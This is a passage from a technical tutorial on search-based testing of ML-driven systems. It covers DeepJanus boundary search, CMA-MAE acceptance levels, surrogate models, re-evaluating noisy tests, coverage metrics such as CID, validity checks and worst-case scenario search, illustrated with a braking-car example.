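DeepJanus starts from seeds, which are inputs that the system handles correctly. For digits, Riccio and Tonella took 100 correctly classified images of a 5. For roads, they generated 12 valid roads on which the car stayed in its lane. DeepJanus copies each seed twice and slightly changes one copy, which gives it a pair of similar inputs. It then repeats five steps:

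1. It selects parent pairs and copies them.
2. It changes one member of each copy by moving a control point of the digit's outline or of the road. If the result breaks a rule (a road may not cross itself, for example) or duplicates its parent or its partner, DeepJanus tries again.
3. It replaces a few of the worst pairs in the population with new pairs made from seeds.
4. It runs the system on the new inputs, scores all the pairs, and offers those that span the boundary to the archive.
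5. It keeps the best pairs, from parents and offspring together, for the next round.

For the braking car, a seed at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m might give a first pair with gaps of 45 and 42 m. The margins are 10 and 7 m, so f₂, their product, is 70. Changing the 45 m gap to 38 m lowers f₂ to 21. If the next change reduces the 42 m gap to 34 m, one test passes and the other fails, so f₂ drops to −1. Each change requires only one new run.

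The other score is f₁, which DeepJanus tries to make as large as possible:

f₁ = sparseness − k × distance between the pair's members

DeepJanus combines the two scores using NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for searches with several goals. One pair dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. NSGA-II gives the top rank to pairs that no other pair dominates, and breaks ties within a rank in favor of pairs whose scores are least like the others'. The table compares three braking pairs when the archive holds only the pair at 16 m/s with gaps of 24.5 and 23.5 m, and k is 0.1.

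| Pair | f₁ (higher is better) | f₂ (lower is better) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s, gaps 31 and 30 m | 0.15 | 1.3 | no pair dominates it |
| 10 m/s, gaps 16 and 15 m | 0.33 | 17.8 | no pair dominates it |
| 12 m/s, gaps 25 and 24 m | 0.20 | 90 | the 10 m/s pair dominates it |

The first pair is closest to the boundary and the second is furthest from the archive, so both are worth developing.

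Pairs that span the boundary all have an f₂ of −1, so among the two objectives they differ only in f₁. Under the published formula, once a pair is in the archive its sparseness is zero, because its nearest archive member is itself. This lowers its f₁, and the search moves on to other parts of the boundary.

The search can still get stuck, so DeepJanus replaces some of the most dominated pairs in each round. It makes the new pairs from seeds that haven't yet produced an archive member, or from random seeds if all of them have. A seed that hasn't produced one may lie near a part of the boundary that the rest of the population cannot easily reach.

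### What DeepJanus's settings cost

DeepJanus changes one input per offspring pair, so the number of runs is roughly the population size times the number of rounds, plus some more for replacement pairs.

| | Digits | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the population | 100 | 12 |
| Rounds | 4,000 | 100 |
| Runs for changed inputs | 400,000 | 1,200 |
| Runs for replacement pairs, at most | 40,000 | 200 |

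Testing a road takes longer than testing a digit because it requires a simulated drive rather than one quick calculation by the classifier. If each drive took 30 seconds, 1,200 drives would take ten hours. Riccio and Tonella repeated the search ten times for each version of each system.

These totals assume that the program stores every margin. DeepJanus rescores parents and offspring in each round because sparseness changes as the archive grows. In a deterministic simulator, the margin of an unchanged test stays the same, so the test doesn't need to be rerun. A program that reran both members of all 24 road pairs in every round would need 4,800 drives, about four times as many.

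### An acceptance level that rises slowly

DeepJanus changes inputs at random and keeps the best results. Q-DEG, the method for robot models, also learns which changes are promising. Its optimiser, CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the inputs, samples a batch from it, ranks the results, and shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones. In the braking car example, CMA-ES could learn that a higher speed needs a larger gap and start changing the two together.

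The ranking needs a score that distinguishes the candidates. One option is the improvement over the best test already in the same cell. But Q-DEG's score can take only four values, so many improvements would tie. Zhao and colleagues therefore use CMA-MAE, which gives each cell an acceptance level, t. The optimiser's reward is the amount by which a candidate's score, f, exceeds that level:

reward = f − t

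new t = (1 − α) × t + α × (the larger of f and t)

The learning rate α controls how fast the level rises. In Q-DEG, α is 0.1 and the level t starts at zero. Suppose two environments fall in the same cell, the first with a failure rate of 0.75 and the second with 0.5. The first earns a reward of 0.75 and raises the level to 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The second earns 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425 and raises the level to 0.9 × 0.075 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1175. The table repeats the calculation for the two extreme learning rates.

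| α | Reward for 0.75 | Level afterwards | Reward for 0.5 | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.1175 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

With α = 0, the archive has no effect on the reward. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), which introduced the method, shows that candidates are then ranked exactly as in CMA-ES, so the search is pure optimisation. With α = 1, a candidate is rewarded only for beating its cell's record, and the search moves to new cells almost immediately. This setting explores the most, although a high failure rate in a new cell still gets a larger reward than a low one.

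With a learning rate of 0.1, the search stays in a productive cell for a while. If every environment there has a failure rate of 0.75, the reward for the fifth is 0.49, slightly less than the reward for an environment with a rate of 0.5 in an unvisited cell. Nikolaidis points out that this also helps when every failure gets the same score. The levels rise in cells the search visits often, so it drifts towards those it has visited less.

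In the example, if a cell could hold only one environment, the second would replace the first because its value of 0.5 exceeds the acceptance level of 0.075. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) therefore advises storing the best solutions separately.

Q-DEG's grid has 100 × 100 cells, so its budget of 800 environments can fill at most 8 per cent of them. An acceptance level affects the reward only when a second candidate lands in the same cell, so a tester with a similar budget may need larger cells for the levels to matter.

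To collect near-failures on the braking car, the tester could score each test as −|m| and start every cell's level at −10. A test with a margin of 2 m would then receive a reward of 8 and raise its cell's level to −9.2.

### Predicting results to save runs

A surrogate model is a fast approximation that predicts a test's result from its inputs. The tester can use it to screen thousands of candidates and run only the promising ones. For a near-failure archive, a promising test has a predicted margin near zero or a predicted chance of failure near one half. Most published work looks for likely failures instead.

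Nikolaidis describes a way to train the surrogate during the search. In an inner loop, quality-diversity search fills a temporary archive using only the surrogate's predictions. In an outer loop, the program runs a sample of those tests in the simulator, uses the true results to update the real archive, and retrains the surrogate on them. The surrogate needs retraining because the search moves away from its training data. In *Energy and Quality of Surrogate-Assisted Search Algorithms* (2025), the errors of surrogates trained only in advance grew as the search went on.

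In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many runs a surrogate can save. They trained their surrogate to predict, step by step, how a test would unfold, using the logs of three agents that had learned by trial and error to park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and drive around a track. Each method proposed 50 tests, and the simulator ran each test once. For parking, DreamTest's best version found an average of 14.5 failures that weren't in the log, while 50 random tests found 0.5. At that rate, random testing would need about 1,450 runs to find as many.

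The predictions were still wrong more often than right. DreamTest expected all 50 parking tests to fail, but about 35 passed or repeated a known failure. It found 21.5 new failures for the humanoid and 12.2 for the track. The saving also depended on a log of 5,099 parking runs, which a tester of a finished product may not have.

Using a surrogate can also make the failures less diverse. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware Mini, a driving program, in a scenario where a pedestrian crosses the road. A search that used a surrogate found an average of 164 failures per run, compared with 76 for a search that ran every test in a detailed simulator. But when the researchers grouped similar failures, the search with the surrogate covered only 11 per cent of the groups, while the other search covered 60 per cent. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses this problem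 by giving the search two goals, a high predicted chance of failure and diverse inputs.

SimFusion predicts whether a fast, simplified simulator would give the same verdict as the detailed one, which is simpler than predicting the test's result. If it confidently predicts that they would agree, it runs the test in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. Across three scenarios, it used 31 per cent fewer detailed runs than the search without a fast simulator and found 2.1 times as many failures. In the pedestrian scenario, the failures it found covered 94 per cent of the groups.

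When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16 per cent in a motorway scenario. SimFusion found only 17 to 22 per cent more failures than choosing a simulator at random, so much of its advantage may come simply from having a fast simulator.

Collecting the training data for the pedestrian scenario took 7.4 hours, and each search took three hours. Including the collection time, spread over six searches, raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. A tester should therefore expect to reuse such a model before it saves time.

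The savings will probably be smaller for near-failures. Suppose a fast simulator gets the braking car's stopping distance wrong by 1 m. It still classifies almost all tests correctly as pass or fail, but its errors fall within a metre of the boundary, where the tester wants to search.

Testers can also use a model to choose which tests to run, without substituting its predictions for any runs. In *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, Sorokin (2024) repeatedly trained a classifier on all the tests so far and sampled new ones from the region where it predicted failure. On an automated parking system, this method found an average of 93 distinct failures in about 1,000 runs, compared with 28 for random testing. The system had only three inputs, and a classifier needs more data when there are many inputs. A tester could look for near-failures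 by sampling along the edge of the predicted failure region instead of throughout it.

### Running stored tests again

When results vary from run to run, an archive that keeps the highest scores tends to keep tests that scored high by luck. Suppose again that the braking car's reaction time varies between 0.4 and 0.6 s. At 20 m/s and a gap of 36 m, it fails in a quarter of its runs. The chance that it fails exactly three of four runs, and so scores 75 per cent, is about 5 per cent. If the search tries 20 such tests in one cell, the chance that at least one scores 75 per cent is about 62 per cent, and the archive keeps that test.

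New runs correct the error if the tester leaves out the original four. In 16 new runs, the test fails four times on average, which gives the correct failure rate of 25 per cent. Including the original four runs, three of which failed, would give 7 failures out of 20, or 35 per cent.

Margins have the same problem. At a gap of 36.9 m, the car's average margin is 1.9 m, but about one run in twenty gives a margin within 0.1 m of zero. A search that keeps the smallest margins will tend to pick up such runs.

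Noise can also put a test in the wrong cell if the test's descriptor is based on the system's behaviour. Grillotti, Lim and Flageat (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, report that archives which always keep the best-scoring solution often fill with solutions whose results don't repeat. Their remedy is to mutate each solution in a finished archive so that it is more likely to land in its own cell and score well there. They report that this improved quality and coverage by at least 50 per cent, but it needs many further runs.

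Rerunning archive members during the search helps, but it makes comparisons with newcomers unfair. A newcomer that failed in three of four rollouts could replace an archive member that failed in 12 of 24, although the second result is much more reliable. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) proposes running each newcomer as many times as the median archive member. This makes the comparison fairer, but each newcomer needs more rollouts as the search continues.

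Stored results also go out of date when the system changes. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged parking tests with the final version of the agent, which had kept learning after many of the original runs. Only 2 per cent of the verdicts changed, but 71 of the recorded failures, about 60 per cent, now passed. An archive of near-failures is likely to be even more sensitive, because a small change in the system can change the verdicts of many tests close to the boundary between passing and failing.

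### Dividing the budget

The tester should set aside rollouts for re-evaluation before starting the search, because a search can use up any budget it is given. Suppose the budget is 3,200 rollouts, the search runs each test four times, and the tester wants to report about 20 near-failures.

1. Reserve 640 rollouts for re-evaluation. This is enough to run 40 tests 16 times each, so up to half of them can turn out to be unsuitable.
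2. Spend 320 rollouts on 80 possible seeds from different parts of the validity domain. Use those that pass as starting points, and keep any that are already near failure.
3. Spend the remaining 2,240 rollouts on the search, which covers 560 tests or 70 batches of eight. Save every result.
4. Choose 40 well-separated tests from the saved results and run each one 16 more times. Report those that fail between 4 and 12 times, with their new failure rates.

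These shares are a starting point, and a tester should adjust them to the system. One experiment in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) used 70 runs. The first 10 were random, and the other 60 came in batches of three. With small batches, results can guide the search sooner, but computers that can run many tests at once are used less fully.

Finding good seeds is worth part of the test budget because a search that starts in a poor region can waste the rest. When Zhao and colleagues sampled environments uniformly over the full permitted ranges instead of near the default scene, they found no near-failures in 3,200 rollouts for one of their three robot models, because it failed too consistently in those environments.

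If the system gives the same result every time a test is run, one run per test is enough for the search. The tester can then use the runs held in reserve to check that small changes to the chosen tests' inputs change the verdict.

### Signs of a stalled search

The clearest sign that the search has stalled is a long run of candidates that neither enter the archive nor improve it. If 100 independent candidates in a row have failed to enter, the chance that the next one will is probably below 3 per cent. At four rollouts per candidate, finding a new member would then take more than 130 rollouts on average. Q-DEG uses a stricter test and restarts CMA-ES if no environment in a batch earns a positive reward. It restarts from the environment with the highest failure rate in a randomly chosen occupied cell.

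If f₂ stops falling while it is still positive, the pairs aren't reaching the boundary, perhaps because the margin is flat or the mutations are too small. If nearly all the archive members descend from two or three seeds, the search is probably confined to one area, and adding new pairs from the unused seeds may help. Changing how the search chooses parents, the archive members it mutates, is less likely to help, since Calamita and colleagues found no benefit from favouring particular ones.

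A search also stops finding new members when it has filled the archive. To distinguish a full archive from a stalled search, the tester can run a short second search from different seeds and offer its results to the first archive. If several of them enter without competing for a place, the first search had stalled. If none do, the archive may be full, or both searches may have missed the same part of the boundary.

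## Checking coverage, validity and usefulness

When a search ends, testers often summarise the archive's diversity in a single number. An archive can score well even if it misses most of the failure boundary, and the score does not measure whether the tests are valid.

### Measures of spread

Archive size is the simplest measure, but lowering the distance threshold raises it even if the search has found nothing new. An archive with a threshold of 0.2 keeps at most two of the braking pairs at 10, 12 and 14 m/s, while one with a threshold of 0.1 keeps all three. Sizes are therefore comparable only between archives that use the same distance function and threshold.

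Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of archive members. Putze and colleagues show that adding a copy of an existing scenario can raise it. If the original lies at the edge of the set, its copy is far from most other members and raises the average. They also tried the average distance from each member to its nearest neighbour, which falls when a copy is added. But this measure also falls sharply when the search finds a second test in a newly discovered area.

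The table compares three archives for the braking car. All their tests lie exactly on the failure boundary, and distances are in scaled units.

| Speeds in the archive (m/s) | Size | Mean pairwise distance | Mean distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 5, 5, 5, 25, 25 | 5 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 5, 25 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

An engineer learns the most from the first archive, but it has the lowest mean pairwise distance. The third archive scores highest on both distance measures but has no tests between the two extremes. Adding a test at 15 m/s would reduce its mean distance to the nearest neighbour from 1.28 to 0.62.

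Average diversity may barely change even when an archive covers more areas, as an example from outside testing shows. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a quality-diversity search that recommends items and gives a written reason for each. In a search for companies that Walt Disney might acquire, the full method's final archives averaged 214 entries, and a simpler version's averaged 135. Mean diversity was almost the same, at 0.352 and 0.353 respectively. Yet the larger archives filled 26 per cent of the cells on a shared map and the smaller ones 18 per cent, so some of the extra entries did reach new areas. The diversity figure also depends on the model that converts text into numbers for comparison. When a different language model wrote the reasons, the full method's diversity was 0.32 with one conversion model and 0.52, in a single run, with another.

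DeepHyperion's measures use the cells of its feature map. Zohdinasab and colleagues count the cells that contain a failure, then calculate how far apart those cells are:

misbehaviour sparseness = average, over all failing cells, of the distance to the furthest failing cell

Distance here is the number of steps along rows and columns. Coverage sparseness is the same calculation for all filled cells, whether or not they contain failures. On a map of 25 × 25 cells, failures in two opposite corners give a sparseness of 48. Failures in all 625 cells give only 36.5, because cells near the middle are closer to the cell furthest from them. Any report of sparseness therefore has to include the number of cells used in the calculation.

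In ten-hour runs on the lane-keeping car, DeepHyperion's failures filled an average of 53.4 cells on a map whose axes were two measures of driving behaviour, while DeepJanus's filled 5.1. The comparison favours DeepHyperion because it searched for severe failures across those same axes, whereas DeepJanus spread its tests by road shape and looked for the boundary between passing and failing.

Another common measure for grid archives is the sum of quality scores over all filled cells. It combines coverage and quality, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Suppose the quality score for the braking car is 60 − |m|. A test on the boundary adds 60 to the sum, and three tests that each pass with 40 m to spare together add the same amount. The scores also have to be positive, because with −|m| as the score, filling a new cell would normally lower the sum.

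The number of failure clusters seems closer to what an engineer wants to know, but it depends on how close two tests must be to be linked in the same cluster. The near-failures at 8, 12, 16 and 24 m/s in the opening example form four clusters if we link tests within a distance of 0.2 of each other, two at 0.3 and one at 0.6. Putze and colleagues wanted a measure that favours thinly sampled areas, but dropped that requirement because they couldn't find a satisfactory way to fix a cluster's radius in advance.

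### Comparing the archive with known failures

All these measures look only at what the search found. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, compare it with failures found independently. They run the system on an evenly spaced grid of inputs and call the grid points that fail the reference set. Their Coverage Inverted Distance, or CID, is the average distance from a reference point to the nearest failure that the search found:

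CID = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here n is the number of reference points and dᵢ is the distance from the i-th reference point to its nearest test. A lower CID means better coverage. Adding a duplicate test leaves CID unchanged, and adding a new test never increases it.

A tester could apply the same formula to near-failures with reference points on the boundary. With one point every 2.5 m/s from 5 to 25 m/s, the first braking archive in the table has a CID of 0.07, and the other two have 0.28. This ranks the useful archive first, and the copies don't improve the score.

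A good near-failure archive does not cover the whole failing region, so the choice of reference set matters. For example, the failure at 25 m/s with no gap is about 0.6 from the nearest point on the curve. If the reference set included such failures, even an archive of perfect boundary tests would score poorly.

CID can also be misleading if a small failing area falls between grid points, because the reference set then contains no points from it. Even if the area is in the reference set, the average may hide the fact that the search missed it. Suppose 98 of 100 reference points are 0.05 from the nearest test, and the other two, in a separate area that the search missed, are 0.8 away. The CID is 0.065, only slightly worse than the 0.05 it would be if the search had covered both areas equally well. Reporting the largest distance as well would reveal the missed area.

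The main obstacle is the number of simulations required. For a parking system with three inputs, Sorokin and colleagues tested every combination of 25 values for each input, which took 15,625 simulations. They give the time as 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another. Each search they were evaluating used only 2,000 simulations. With 25 inputs, as in Q-DEG, trying just two values of each would take more than 33 million tests. Sorokin and colleagues therefore recommend CID for comparing search algorithms on small problems, not for judging every new archive.

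### Why Pareto optimisation can miss failures

DeepJanus uses NSGA-II, which, like similar algorithms, searches for the Pareto set, the inputs that no other input dominates. Sorokin and colleagues argue that this set is too thin to cover the failing region. They assume that the failing results have as many dimensions as there are objectives. With two objectives, the failing results then fill an area on a plot of one objective against the other, but the undominated results form at most a curve along its edge. Likewise, they claim that if the failing inputs fill an area, the Pareto set is at most a line through it.

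Suppose a search on the braking car tries to minimise both the margin and the speed, to find severe failures and failures at low speed. At any given speed, the margin is lowest at zero gap, so the Pareto set is the line g = 0. The failing region lies between that line and the failure curve. A fully converged search would end with no tests in most of this region and none near the failure curve.

The step from results to inputs does not hold for every problem. With two inputs and three objectives, the Pareto set can be an area. For example, if the objectives are to minimise the distances to three fixed points in a plane, every point in the triangle between them is Pareto-optimal. A thin Pareto set is more typical when there are fewer objectives than inputs, as in the parking experiment. Thinness alone doesn't prove poor coverage, because a list of random tests has no area either. Experiments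 are needed to measure how far the tests are from the failures they miss.

In the parking experiment, a pedestrian steps into the path of a car that is parking itself. The inputs are the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and when the pedestrian starts walking. The objectives are to minimise the distance between them, adjusted to favour a pedestrian in front of the car, and to maximise the car's speed when they are closest. The researchers defined failure in three ways, from loose to strict, and ran each search ten times. They counted every failure found during a run, including those later dropped from the population. The table shows the average CID.

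| Definition of failure | Share of grid points that fail | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with novelty | OMOPSO | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 | 0.171 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 | 0.272 |

OMOPSO is a Pareto-based algorithm in which candidates move through the input space like a swarm. Random testing had the best average in every row, although its advantage over NSGA-II under the strict definition was not statistically significant. In one run with the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures crowded together, while random testing found 89 spread out. NSGA-II was still faster at finding a first failure, needing an average of 1.5 rounds under the loose definition, compared with 5 for random testing.

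Random testing also covered failures better than the other methods on a handwritten digit classifier, under all three definitions of failure. But 18 to 27 per cent of the digit reference tests failed, so random testing had plenty of failures to find. If failures are much rarer or the system has many more inputs, random testing may find too few failures to cover anything.

Earlier comparisons of diversity reached conflicting results. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Ebadi and colleagues (2021) found that a genetic algorithm produced more diverse tests than random testing, measured by the average Euclidean distance between failing tests. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) measured overlap between tests and found random testing more diverse than NSGA-II. The systems also differed, so the measure may not be the only reason the results conflict.

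### What the result means for an archive with a novelty objective

The theoretical argument does not directly apply to DeepJanus. One of its objectives changes whenever the archive changes, so the search has no fixed Pareto set to converge to. The archive also keeps boundary pairs after the population has moved elsewhere.

The column for NSGA-II with novelty gives results for part of this design. Sorokin and colleagues added an archive, a novelty objective and a step that replaces the most dominated tests, all modelled on DeepJanus. On average, these additions closed 52.1 per cent of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing. The extended search was still significantly worse than random testing in four of the six combinations of system and failure definition, and not significantly different in the other two.

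However, the extended search kept its original objectives, which favour severe failures, and the reference set covered the whole failing region. DeepJanus looks for the boundary, which random testing seldom hits, so the study doesn't show that random testing would cover a boundary better than DeepJanus. Still, the study shows that a novelty objective doesn't guarantee coverage, so a tester should run random testing as a baseline, with the same budget.

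### Validity in the DeepJanus experiments

An archive can cover the boundary well and still consist mostly of tests that the system is not required to pass. To study this, Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each system. The good digit classifier correctly identified 99.1 per cent of ordinary test images, while the poor one managed 84.3 per cent because it was trained with a much lower learning rate. The good lane-keeping system learned from 30 varied roads, and the poor one learned from a single road with regular, wave-like bends.

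To check whether failing roads were valid, the researchers used an American highway design guideline that sets a minimum bend radius of 47 feet at 15 mph, the car's speed in the simulation. They counted a road as invalid if it had a tighter bend. For digits, they showed 90 misclassified boundary images from each version to people recruited online, and counted an image as valid if the person recognised the intended digit.

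| System | Version | Valid failing tests | Invalid failing tests | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | good | 69 | 21 | 77% |
| Digits | poor | 82 | 8 | 91% |
| Roads | good | 1 | 141 | 0.7% |
| Roads | poor | 56 | 173 | 24% |

The poor version had a larger share of valid failures in both cases. For digits, though, people could still read most of the images that the good version misclassified. Their average confidence in the digits they recognised was lower for the good version's images (0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2) than for the poor version's (1.52).

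The road result depends heavily on the minimum bend radius required for a road to count as valid. The good version's only valid failure exceeded the guideline's minimum by 0.37 feet, or about 11 cm. The tightest bends in the poor version's 56 valid roads had an average radius of 49.3 feet, so a minimum of 50 feet would probably have made most of those roads invalid. The guideline also describes good practice, which existing roads may not meet, so drivers may encounter some of the bends that counted as invalid.

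The digit result has a different weakness, since only one person judged each image. One careless or unusually skilled reader could change the verdict on nine images. The survey included a trivial digit as an attention check, which should have caught the most careless readers. Having several people judge each image would also show the tester which images were ambiguous.

Riccio and Tonella also asked pairs of people to compare a failing input from each version. In 77 of 100 digit comparisons, both people found the poor version's image easier to recognise, and in 4 both chose the good version's. For roads, both judged the poor version's road easier to drive in 79 comparisons and the good version's in 9. Each survey had nine real comparisons and one obvious attention check, so each total of 100 probably includes ten checks, but the preference is clear even without them.

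### The radius and the comparison with DLFuzz

The validity check needs people or a design rule. Riccio and Tonella also wanted a number that a program could calculate, so they defined a radius:

radius = average distance of the boundary inputs from a simple reference input

The reference input is either a straight road or a digit in a clear computer font. The outer radius uses the failing member of each pair, and the inner radius uses the passing member. A larger radius should mean that an input can differ more from the reference before the system fails.

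| Outer radius | Good version | Poor version | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.60 | 10.33 | 2.6% | 0.0006 |
| Roads | 57.24 | 55.57 | 3.0% | 0.093 |

Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The difference for digits is roughly equivalent to completely changing 112 pixels rather than 107. This small difference is statistically significant because the radius varied little from run to run. For roads, the difference in outer radius does not meet the researchers' own 5 per cent significance level, although their text calls it significant. The difference in inner radius does meet it, with radii of 55.97 for the good version and 52.85 for the poor one.

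An average radius can also hide the most important failures. If one failure is 5 units from the reference and another is 15, the average is 10, the same as for two failures that are both 10 units away. The failure at 5 is much closer to an ordinary input and probably deserves attention first, so the tester can report the smallest distance along with the average.

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, a tool that changes an image's pixels directly until the classifier fails. DeepJanus's outer radius distinguished the good digit classifier from the poor one, although by a small amount. DLFuzz's outer radius was 9.89 for the good classifier and 9.98 for the poor one, a difference that was not significant and went in the wrong direction.

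They also interpret DeepJanus's larger radius as evidence that it explored the boundary more thoroughly. That doesn't follow, because radius measures distance from a reference input, not how spread out the inputs are. DLFuzz is designed to keep each image close to its seed, so we would expect its radius to be smaller. They support the claim that DeepJanus's images look more realistic only with examples, since survey participants did not judge any DLFuzz images. The comparison covered only digits because DLFuzz alters single images and can't test a car over a whole drive.

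These experiments date from 2020 and used a small digit classifier and a lane-keeping system in one simulator. They are still good evidence that a boundary search can distinguish a badly trained system from a well-trained one. They also show that validity checks can change the result greatly, since even for the badly trained driver, three-quarters of the failing roads were invalid. They do not show that the method can distinguish two versions of similar quality, and their shares of valid tests cannot be used to predict the share for a larger system.

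### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

The share of tests in an archive that fail does not estimate how often the system fails in use. Every DeepJanus pair contains one test that passes and one that fails, so half the tests in its archive fail no matter how good the system is.

The parking experiment shows how much the share of failing tests depends on the search. With the loose definition of failure, 21 per cent of the tests in one NSGA-II run failed, compared with about 4 per cent in one random run on the same system. Even in the random run, all combinations of speed and timing were equally likely, which is not true of real pedestrians and cars. To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs a separate sample of tests that reflects how often each situation occurs, or weights that correct for the difference.

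### A checklist for a finished archive

Someone who receives an archive can check it in five steps.

1. Find out whether the search ran several times, with different starting inputs and different random numbers. For NSGA-II on the parking system under the medium definition, the CID averaged 0.338 with a standard deviation of 0.155, so one run could look much better or worse than the next. If only one run exists, run the search again and see whether it adds distinct tests.

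2. Reproduce the failures on the current version of the system, and calculate the failure rates from the new runs alone.

3. Remove invalid tests according to a rule written down beforehand, and ask at least two people to judge unclear cases. Report how many tests the archive had before and after. Keep the removed tests in a separate file with the reason for each, in case the requirements change.

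4. Group the failures by cause and report the number of causes as well as the number of tests. The braking failures at 12 and 24 m/s are far apart, but both happen because the car needs more room to stop than it has. A distance between tests can suggest groups, but an engineer has to confirm the causes.

5. Explain the empty regions. A region may be empty because its inputs are impossible or invalid, because the system passes there comfortably, or because the search never reached it. In the braking archive with no tests between 16 and 24 m/s, two runs at 20 m/s would settle the question. The car fails at a gap of 30 m and passes at 40 m, so the boundary crosses the region and the archive missed it. If 30 random tests in an empty region all pass, the share of inputs that fail there is probably below 10 per cent, but a small failing area could still remain.

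## Comparison with optimisation for the most hazardous input

Even a carefully checked archive can't show that a system is safe, because the search may have missed some failures. Worst-case search can in principle show safety across the whole validity domain, because if the lowest margin of any valid test is positive, all the others are too.

### The argument for worst-case search

Hauer and Holzmüller (2019) present a method for testing automated driving in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*. They divide driving into types of situation, such as lane changes, and describe each type by a few parameters with permitted ranges. For each type, an optimiser looks for the scenario in which the system behaves worst. If the car stays within its safe operating range in that scenario, they assume it does so in every scenario of that type.

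The tester gets one worst score for each type of situation and can compare these scores between versions of the system. After an update, a new search shows whether an improvement in one type has made another worse. Hauer and Holzmüller advise keeping the parameter ranges and scoring functions for this purpose, because a scenario that exposed a fault in one version may be useless for testing a slightly different one.

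Worst-case search is especially useful when the system never fails. Suppose the braking car only has to stop for obstacles at least 55 m away. Its worst valid test is then v = 25, g = 55, which it passes with 3.4 m to spare. A near-failure archive with a tolerance of 0.5 m would be empty, so the tester couldn't tell from it whether the car's smallest margin was 0.6 m or 3.4 m.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

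This method requires the optimiser to find the true minimum. For the braking car this is easy, because the minimum is always at the highest speed and shortest gap. A system that contains a neural network may have many separate failures, and the optimiser can settle on a mild one. According to Hauer and Holzmüller, testers usually can't know in advance which algorithm will find the optimum most reliably. They say that worst-case scenarios support a safety argument but don't guarantee that the system has no faults. Repeating the search helps to some extent, but if each independent search has a one-in-five chance of reaching the worst region, there is still an 11 per cent chance that ten searches will all miss it.

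A tester can prove that a domain is safe if they know a limit on how fast the margin changes. For the braking car, changing the speed by 1 m/s alters the margin by at most 3.6 m, and changing the gap by 1 m alters it by 1 m. Suppose the tester runs every whole-number speed from 5 to 25 m/s at gaps of 55, 57 and 59 m, which takes 63 tests. Every input with a gap of 55 to 60 m is then within 0.5 m/s and 1 m of a test, so its margin is at most 2.8 m lower than that test's. The lowest margin among the 63 tests is 3.4 m, so the car is safe throughout. Testers rarely know such a limit for a neural network, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number of input variables.

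The score must also measure the right hazard. A positive braking margin means that the car stopped before the obstacle, but it may still have been hit from behind. Hauer and Holzmüller describe a similar problem with scores that reward distance from other vehicles. Under such a score, the best possible system would always keep the greatest distance, and in dense traffic it might never change lanes. They suggest a second search for the largest gap that the car does not use.

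The search space has to exclude impossible tests without excluding realistic ones. If it contains tests that no system could pass, the optimiser is likely to return one of them. If it is too narrow, the worst case in it may be safe even though real failures lie outside the search space. Hauer and Holzmüller recommend setting the ranges from recorded driving and published road guidelines.

*Dynasto*, which trains another car to cause collisions with the car under test, uses a rule to discard unfair collisions. If the other car pulls in or brakes ahead of the tested car, it must leave at least this distance:

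d = (v₁² − v₂²)/10 + 0.2v₁ + 5

Here v₁ is the tested car's speed and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 m/s² and that the tested car reacts in 0.2 s, and it adds a minimum distance of 5 m. At 25 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, the required distance is 32.5 m, so the method discards a collision caused by the other car pulling in only 20 m ahead. It also discards collisions in which the other car accelerates into the back of the tested car. The researchers calibrated these rules on 50 scenarios that people had labelled.

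### The argument against it

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) argues that the most adversarial scenario is usually of little interest because it is easy to find and unlikely to occur. The paper studies shared control, in which a person guides a robot arm with a joystick while the robot works out which object the person wants and helps reach it. The worst scenario might be a person who keeps pushing the joystick in the wrong direction. An engineer learns more by finding how inaccurate the steering can be before the robot fails, or how far apart two objects must be for the robot to tell which one the person wants.

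This argument is strongest when the margin falls steadily towards one edge of the search space, as it does for the braking car, because the limits the tester set then determine where the worst case lies. It is weaker for a perception fault that occurs only under an unusual combination of conditions. Such a fault may be hard to find, and may be serious enough to matter even if it is rare.

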